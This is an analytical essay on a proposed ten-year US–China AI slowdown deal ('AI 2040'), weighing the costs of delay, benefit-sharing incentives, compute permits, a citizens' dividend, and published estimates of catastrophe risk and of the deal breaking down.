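A slowdown might even help some investors. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the risks surrounding AI-driven growth raise the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, by about 3 percentage points. If a credible deal made disaster less likely, investors might accept a lower return and pay more for shares outside the AI industry. But a poorly prepared halt could cause a crash. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

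### Other dangers during the wait

Delay also adds to the risk of extinction from dangers other than AI. If those dangers carry a 0.05% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a ten-year slowdown adds about half a percentage point of risk. The slowdown lowers the total risk of extinction only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that. People who give enormous weight to future generations can almost ignore the deaths from disease in the earlier calculation, but they can't ignore this added risk of extinction.

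Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two kinds of risk. In the model, developers should wait until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the other risks would add during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so they may respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner.

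AI that already exists might also increase the other dangers. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, because they could quickly help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines need long clinical trials. *AI 2040* would keep such systems in wide use for years, which would add to the danger if Bostrom is right. Stopping completely before AI reaches that level would avoid the added danger but would also give up the medical research.

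Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do harm beyond the delay itself. An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would be useful. A pause could also cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to each other, or turn into a permanent ban that nobody formally decided on. Finke wants treaties to include conditions for relaxing their limits, partly because of the benefits that would otherwise be lost.

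### Whether delay is the larger harm

Some people say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. This is a strong objection to waiting forever but a weaker one to a ten-year slowdown, which most people alive today would survive.

Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power over risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The break-even calculation partly supports them. A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people is 830 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 13 years. A ten-year delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile even if better AI could have prevented every death in the meantime. A delay that removed half the risk would be worthwhile only if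 AI could have prevented fewer than about two-thirds of those deaths.

Häggström rejects Bostrom's case for speed more bluntly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People his age have more to gain than most from early medical advances, but if he thinks a race is likely to kill him, he has little reason to expect a faster one to improve his chances of receiving them.

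Bostrom doesn't present his models as a policy. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he didn't analyse how to minimise existential risk, and that such an analysis would matter for deciding which timeline is best overall. Including future generations would favour longer delays, provided the delays make AI safer.

Alexander argues that people who want faster progress should like *AI 2040*, because the world it describes would grow faster, even with a slowdown, than the one they imagine. This holds only if his view of AI is right. If AI can't produce explosive growth, the slowdown would delay useful medicines to prevent an intelligence explosion that wasn't coming, and the boom that is supposed to compensate for the delay wouldn't happen. Alexander accepts that he would then be wrong about everything but thinks the choice wouldn't matter much,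 although it would matter to patients waiting for those medicines.

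## Sharing benefits and access to win participation

A government will agree to a slowdown only if it expects to do better inside the deal than outside it. The leading country mostly wants to avoid a disaster without losing its lead. A country that is behind wants to catch up, or at least to know that nobody can shut it out of AI. Countries with no AI industry mainly want access and income. Companies are divided in a similar way, since publishing research hurts the leading company most and helps its weaker rivals. But a government can compel a company to take part, while nobody can easily compel the United States or China.

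### How a transfer can make a deal possible

Suppose a leading country and a follower can either race or slow down together. The table gives invented scores for how well each expects to do, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower | Does the follower join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 50 | 20 | – |
| Slowdown, nothing shared | 75 | 15 | No |
| Slowdown, leader transfers 10 | 65 | 25 | Yes |
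| Slowdown, leader promises 10 but doesn't pay | 75 | 15 | Not if it expects this |

A slowdown raises the combined score from 70 to 90 because it makes a catastrophe less likely. The follower still refuses if it gets nothing in return, since it would give up its chance to overtake. Any transfer between 5 and 25 would leave both countries better off than a race.

Once the follower has slowed down, though, the leader gains 10 by not paying. A follower that expects this will refuse to join, leaving the leader with 50 instead of the 65 it could have had with a believable promise. The follower will join only if it thinks the chance of payment is at least 50%. A promise of 20 would lower that threshold to 25%, but would also double what the leader gains by not paying.

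Paying everything in advance creates the opposite problem, because the follower could take the money and race. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits in diplomacy, suggests that both sides take small, reversible steps, and that countries put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if they break the agreement. If the leader deposited 12, it would save 10 by breaking its promise but lose the 12 it deposited.

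The form of the transfer also matters. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) cite models of competition in which sharing AI technology draws a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the example, research worth 10 to the follower might also raise its expected score in a race from 20 to 30, in which case it would do better to leave the agreement and race with what it had learned.

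Transfers to the follower can't help if the leader prefers to race. If American leaders expect to win safely and score a race at 80, they will refuse a slowdown even if they don't have to share anything. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal because it is ahead, though he doesn't hold the view strongly. Benefit sharing can settle how to divide the gains from a slowdown only if both governments believe a slowdown would produce gains.

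### What countries could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that can be shared: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds a fourth, a say in decisions.

| What countries share | Main advantage | Main security risk | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Recipients could buy chips or weapons | It can stop future payments |
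| AI services | Recipients don't have to build their own models | Criminals or hostile states could misuse them | Yes, almost at once |
| Compute | Recipients can adapt AI to local needs | Recipients could train dangerous models | Yes if rented, with difficulty if delivered |
| Research | Copies cost almost nothing, and outsiders can check safety | Rivals and covert projects could use it | No |
| A say in decisions | Members can defend their other benefits | Members could block urgent safety measures or leak secrets | Only by reopening the deal |

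The controls that make a benefit safe to share often make it unreliable for the recipient. A supplier of online AI services can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, and a cloud provider can check whether a customer is training a dangerous model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists further precautions, such as offering models one to three generations behind the best, limiting their speed, or sharing only systems built for one field, such as healthcare. But recipients have to worry that the supplier will cut them off for political reasons. Kokotajlo recalls that the Trump administration has already used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, out of concern that users could get around its safeguards.

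Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could become more vulnerable than before if it planned around benefits that later disappeared. They also worry about conditions attached to benefits, such as requiring a country to use only the supplier's cloud or forbidding it to develop competing models.

*AI 2040* offers some protection against this, because a country that lost access to American systems could buy similar Chinese ones. That wouldn't help if the United States and China acted together, since they would jointly control the supply of new chips. The scenario's ban on new advanced open-weight models would also remove the one form of access that nobody can revoke.

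Access to models isn't enough by itself. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. But prices have been falling quickly without any treaty, and a government has little reason to accept limits on AI in return for services it expects to buy cheaply anyway.

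Publishing research has a different weakness as an incentive. Under total research transparency, countries that refuse to join can read the results too. The rewards governments can reserve for members are chips, model access, money and votes.

Money is the most flexible reward, but governments have a poor record of paying it. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of the 31 countries in the OECD's figures exceeded that in 2023. Companies have also backed away from commitments to share profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

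*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, but these would depend on contributions. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use that governments collect at the point of sale. A country with no data centres could raise revenue from foreign AI without waiting for another government to pay. However, it would be taxing its own users, and companies might pass much of the cost on to them.

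A real say in decisions may be the hardest thing for participants to get. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Inviting a recipient to suggest safety tests would be benefit sharing, while giving it a vote on whether to deploy a model would be power sharing. The essay argues that ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade China to give up developing the most advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return.

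Governments can also make staying outside less attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a system in which certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues propose offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure to attract them, and using sanctions where that isn't enough. In the example, the follower would accept a slowdown without any transfer if sanctions cut its score in a race from 20 to 12. But it would then have a reason to cheat or leave as soon as it could.

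### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members to help them develop it if they were able to. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Members have only partly kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many countries use it in medicine, farming and power generation. But in 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their controls, and many developing countries complained that this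 denied them technology they had been promised. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, which gave a country outside the treaty much of the trade that was meant to reward members.

Even so, almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A lasting agreement can evidently include an imperfect promise of benefits. Most members also had other reasons to join, such as fear of a neighbour's bomb or pressure from a superpower, so it is hard to tell how much the benefits contributed. Sharing AI would be riskier in one respect, because the chips and methods used in a hospital could also be used in a covert project, without a further step comparable to enriching uranium.

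### The package in *AI 2040*

China gets the largest concession in *AI 2040*. Its companies could read American research and catch up with the frontier, which Kokotajlo describes as America giving up its lead in algorithms. In return, the United States would lock in an advantage in compute. Kokotajlo has no strong view on the exact terms and expects negotiators to add or remove concessions until both sides accept.

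Kokotajlo suggests that a country such as Mongolia could, in return for hosting the two powers' new data centres, ask to see what happens inside them and to own some of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, other members would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates.

Forethought gives the split of working compute before the deal and in 2040, which shows how far this would go. The last column combines those shares with Davidson's estimate that world compute grows about 10,000-fold.

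| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in its own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | about 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| All other countries | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

The United States would have a much smaller share of a much larger total amount of compute. At today's populations, its compute per person would go from about 40 times China's to about seven times, and from about 125 times the rest of the world's to about 15 times.

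This would be a sharp break from current trends. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2026 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that, by default, countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach a share of around 11%, and Europe will have less than that. All countries other than the United States and China would then have a combined share of less than 22%, under half of their share in *AI 2040*.

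### Permits and the citizens' dividend

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau explains that governments would auction permits that cap new compute and robots, and use the proceeds to pay a citizens' dividend.

For example, a government might sell permits for 100 million robots, each earning its owner $50,000 more than it cost. Competing bidders would push the price of a permit towards $50,000, and the auction would raise up to $5 trillion, or about $14,500 for each American. If the government sold 200 million permits and the extra robots cut the profit per robot to $30,000, the auction would raise $6 trillion. A government that relied on this income might therefore be tempted to loosen the cap.

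The cap also gives China an incentive to join. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's within ten years. A shared limit on growth would reassure whichever country expected to grow more slowly.

By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the dividend replaces the wages most of them have lost. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while a limit of one doubling a year would let the economy grow only fourfold. The $1.6 million therefore can't represent ordinary purchasing power. The dividend is pegged to compute and Alexander adjusts it for extreme deflation, so much of the rise probably reflects the falling price of things that AI and robots produce.

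The dividend would help an American president win voters' support for the deal, but it wouldn't automatically help anyone abroad. Other countries' gains would depend on how governments divided the permits. If they divided them by population, India would receive about 18% and could sell what it didn't need. Most of the money would go to the United States if they divided them by existing compute.

### Strengthening China

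An American government might refuse because the package would leave China stronger if the deal later failed. If neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would enter a race with equally good algorithms and more than half as much compute as the United States. If both sides destroyed them, the chips each country keeps in reserve would restore America's tenfold advantage. But Davidson points out that China would still have the latest algorithms, probably the latest chip technology, and a stronger industrial base. He thinks it very plausible that China would end up dominant.

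In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind normally takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring a follower with that much compute from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A full stop wouldn't keep the leader ahead either, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement would give up America's technological lead.

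Kokotajlo replies that the concession would help persuade China to sign, and that Americans who find it too generous can ask for more in return. China's industrial strength might also matter less than Davidson fears. If America had ten times as much compute as China after the destruction, and China doubled its stock every six months while America took a year, China would need more than three years to catch up. In Davidson's example, an intelligence explosion takes one year with compute back at its pre-deal level. America's reserve might therefore decide the contest, unless it lasted long enough for industrial strength to decide it instead.

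Davidson calls his objection "far from decisive" and would like to see versions of the plan that preserve more of the current balance between the two countries. Locking in a larger share of compute for the United States would do that, but it would give China less reason to join.

### Countries with little leverage

Other countries' promised share of the benefits depends partly on the goodwill of the two leading countries. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because they can't do much with AI. A government that reads this will wonder why the two leading countries would keep sharing the benefits.

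Some countries have more leverage than he implies. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States had to coordinate its chip export controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because those countries hold important parts of the supply chain. The Gulf states can offer energy and capital. Kokotajlo says countries like these would take part in consultations from the start, and that most major countries would join within a year or two. Middle powers could also bargain together, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for joint projects among such countries.

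Most poorer countries, however, have neither chip factories nor spare electricity. The two leaders would need them to keep out smuggled chips and hidden data centres, but threatening sanctions might achieve this more cheaply than sharing the wealth. These countries would do best to insist on benefits they could hold or collect themselves, such as ownership of local data centres, permits they could sell, or a tax on AI use.

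### Governments that stop paying

People who lived on a dividend would depend on future governments to keep paying it. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sets out the argument that a basic income would be fragile once people's labour is worth little. Democracy and the welfare state may have grown after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers, who could organise and strike. Workers would lose that leverage if robots did all the work.

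Alaska shows that a dividend can last but also that politicians can cut it. The state amended its constitution in 1976 to create a fund from its oil revenue and has paid residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The dividend's size has become a perennial political fight, according to *The economy runs on paychecks*, and since 2018 the state has also drawn on the fund to pay for government. Alaskans could at least vote and earn wages, whereas most Americans in *AI 2040* could only vote, and people abroad who relied on American payments could do neither.

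One remedy is for people to own the capital itself instead of receiving payments from it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses combining this with kill switches that would let citizens shut down some of the machines and so regain something like the power to strike. The AI Futures Project relies more on keeping voters powerful, through public AI research and honest AI advisers.

Countries' promises to each other are hardest to trust near the end of the slowdown. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI could let the leading country break almost any commitment with few consequences, and that the mere suspicion of this may lead others to refuse a deal. Under *AI 2040*, no country should gain such an advantage during the slowdown, because progress is gradual and public. Kokotajlo adds that the two leading countries would have more reason each year to keep the deal, since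 its collapse would destroy a larger part of their economies. That protects China, which could retaliate, and perhaps Mongolia, which would have American data centres on its soil. A country that could not retaliate and had no such data centres would have to get its share before superintelligence arrived, or trust whoever controlled it afterwards.

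## How much risk the slowdown would remove, by published estimates

One writer of *AI 2040* estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the ten-year deal well, and a 20% chance if there is no slowdown. But the same writer thinks such a deal has only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

### Who estimated what

The main published figures come from people who worked on the scenario, and date from its release in July 2026 or later.

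| Event | Estimate | Whose judgement | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great future | 95% | One of the scenario's writers | A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows *AI 2040* |
| A great future | 50% | The same writer | A crude ten-year slowdown with harsh limits on all compute |
| A great future | 20% | The same writer | No slowdown |
| The deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years | 48% | AI Futures Project | A deal is in force |
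| A covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to | about 20% | The writer who gave the first three figures | *AI 2040* is in force |
| Total catastrophe | about 15% | Kokotajlo | Governments adopt *AI 2040* |
| Something like *AI 2040* happens | 5–20% | The scenario's writers | Nothing |

Two sources give different versions of the last figure. The 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with Kokotajlo, recorded on 27 and 28 July, gives 5–20% for the plan "or something like it". Friedman reports that individual writers gave the plan a 3–15% chance. Neither source identifies which writer gave which number. The 5–20% range is the better figure for a deal of this general kind, and the lower range may describe a narrower event.

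In the crude slowdown, regulators can't tell safety research from capability research, so their limits slow both. The writer's estimate is 30 points higher with a crude slowdown than with none, and another 45 points higher with a well-run one. On this view, most of the benefit depends on how governments run the slowdown.

The 20% for covert projects is one person's overall judgement. A member of the project gave about 10% for the narrower event of a covert project matching the best human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The writer who gave the 20% considers breakdown the bigger danger, judging it two and a half times as likely and its consequences only slightly better.

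### Why the figures can't simply be combined

The 95% chance of a great future and the 15% chance of catastrophe add up to 110% because they come from different people and are based on different assumptions. The 95% is for a slowdown that goes roughly as the scenario describes, while Kokotajlo's 15% seems to include deals that go wrong.

A future can also fail to be great without being the kind of catastrophe people usually mean by AI risk. In one of the project's tabletop games, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. So the 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown doesn't imply an 80% chance of extinction.

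A breakdown of the deal and a successful covert project could both happen, since the discovery of a covert project might break the deal. Their chances, 50% and 20%, therefore can't simply be added to give a 70% chance of trouble. The chance of at least one would be 60% if the two were independent, and 50% if every successful covert project also broke the deal.

Kokotajlo's 15% is also hard to reconcile with the project's estimate of how likely a deal is to break down. He thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race under current conditions. He expects a broken deal to lead back to a race, which would be "not worse" than if there had been no deal and might be somewhat better. If half of all deals broke down and half of those ended in catastrophe, broken deals alone would add up to a 25% risk. For the total to be 15% at that breakdown rate, broken deals could carry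 a risk of at most 30%, and only if deals that held carried none.

He may expect many of the breakdowns in that 48% to be weakened deals that still do some good. That would fit his ranking of breakdown as second among the ways the plan could fail, behind regulators approving a dangerous system. If he counted every breakdown as a failure, a 48% chance of one would almost certainly put it first.

### A simple model of a deal that may break

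The effect of breakdown is easier to see in a simple model. Let *b* be the chance that the deal breaks. The risk of catastrophe with a slowdown is then

(1 − *b*) × (risk if the deal holds) + *b* × (risk if it breaks).

Suppose, for illustration, that the deal has a 50% chance of breaking down (*b*) and carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if it holds. If the risk without any slowdown (the default risk) is 10%, the slowdown lowers the total risk only if a broken deal carries a risk below 15%. If the default risk is 80%, the slowdown lowers the total risk even if a broken deal makes catastrophe certain, because the total would then be 52.5%.

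The table shows how high the risk from a broken deal could be before the slowdown did more harm than good, again assuming a 5% risk if the deal holds.

| Default risk | 25% chance of breakdown | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 65% | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | Any risk | 95% | 65% |
| 80% | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk |

Davidson argues, in Forethought's post on dry tinder, that the compute overhang matters less the more dangerous a race would be anyway. For example, if the default risk is 10%, and a deal carries a 5% risk if it holds and a 50% risk if it breaks down, a slowdown with even odds of breakdown would raise the total risk to 27.5%. If the default risk is instead 80% and a broken deal carries a 95% risk, the same slowdown would cut the total to 50%.

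The plan has the most to offer people who think a race would probably end badly and that alignment is solvable in about a decade. The table shows the largest benefit for the most pessimistic people because it keeps the risk at 5% whenever the deal holds. But someone who puts the default risk at 95% probably thinks alignment is extremely hard, and may expect ten years to reduce the risk only to 80%. If a broken deal returned it to 95%, the slowdown would remove just 7.5 points on average. It would remove 37.5 points for someone who thinks the risk is 80% without a deal or after a breakdown, and 5% if the deal holds.

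The slowdown also has to remove enough risk to justify the delay. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a ten-year delay has to cut extinction risk by 7.5 points if better AI would eventually prevent every death. If a broken deal is exactly as dangerous as no deal, a slowdown with even odds of breakdown reaches 7.5 points only when the default risk is at least 20%. At a default risk of 10% it removes 2.5 points, which is enough only if better AI would prevent fewer than a third of deaths. (Deals that broke early would cause less delay, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.)

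All these comparisons depend on what would happen without the deal. The writer's 20% chance of a great future applies to a race, but Greenblatt's ranking of plans by political will includes intermediate cases, such as the US government securing one to three years of lead time. If talks with China failed and the United States slowed down anyway, the risk without a deal would probably be lower than in a race, so an international deal would have less risk to remove.

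### How often such deals break

If the chance of breakdown is the same every year, 48% over ten years equals about 6.3% a year. At that rate, a deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. A full stop might have to last for decades, which is why the writer who gave the 95% thinks it would be worse than *AI 2040*.

The deal probably wouldn't fail at a constant rate, though. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. A deal signed in 2029 would face two US presidential elections in its first ten years. If those elections were the only risk, each would have to carry about a 28% chance of ending the deal. Kokotajlo also mentions causes unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

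Nuclear arms control is the closest thing to data, and people interpret it in opposite ways. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) describes how the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties over the last 20 years. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) emphasises that strategic arms control between the two countries lasted more than five decades, through every crisis and change of leadership.

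Two of the treaties that Messmer names, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each lasted about 30 years. That suggests a lower rate of breakdown than 6.3% a year, although two famous treaties are not a random sample. The United States also accused Russia of violating the second treaty about five years before leaving it, so by the project's standard the treaty had already "degraded" by then.

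The five decades of nuclear arms control offer only limited reassurance about an AI deal. They consisted of several treaties, some of which lapsed before anything replaced them. A gap of a few months is too short for either country to build a decisive nuclear advantage, but it could be long enough for an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates from outside the project

Forecasters and researchers unconnected to *AI 2040* have estimated the danger from AI in general, which is some guide to the default risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance. About half or more put the risk below 10%. At that level, the case for a slowdown depends heavily on how dangerous a broken deal would be. The researchers disagreed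 about whether faster or slower progress would be better. They answered before AI was noticeably speeding up AI research, so many may think differently now.

People can discuss AI risk for weeks and still disagree widely about it. In a 2023 project, nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events) and two subject experts, all sceptical of AI risk, spent eight weeks discussing it with worried experts. The sceptics' final median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The worried experts were recommended by the funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so they don't represent experts in general.

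The sceptics' risk estimate implies that even a perfect slowdown could remove only 0.12 percentage points of risk. That reduction would justify a ten-year delay only if better AI would prevent fewer than 2% of deaths. Using the worried group's risk estimate of 20%, the slowdown in the illustration would remove 7.5 percentage points, assuming a broken deal were no more dangerous than no deal.

None of these outsiders estimated how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. The only published estimates of that here come from the scenario's own writers, who recommend the plan. Some of them are good forecasters, including Greenblatt, who finished second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI progress. But contest questions are resolved within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting whether people will keep control of superintelligence.

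The project's tabletop games don't provide the missing data either, because the players decided what happened in them. Kokotajlo says that the ten or so games starting with a deal like the one in *AI 2040* went much better on average. The day after the scenario came out, Larsen wrote that the project still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies. He wants people to write similarly detailed scenarios for competing plans, because hidden difficulties often appear only when someone works through a plan step by step.
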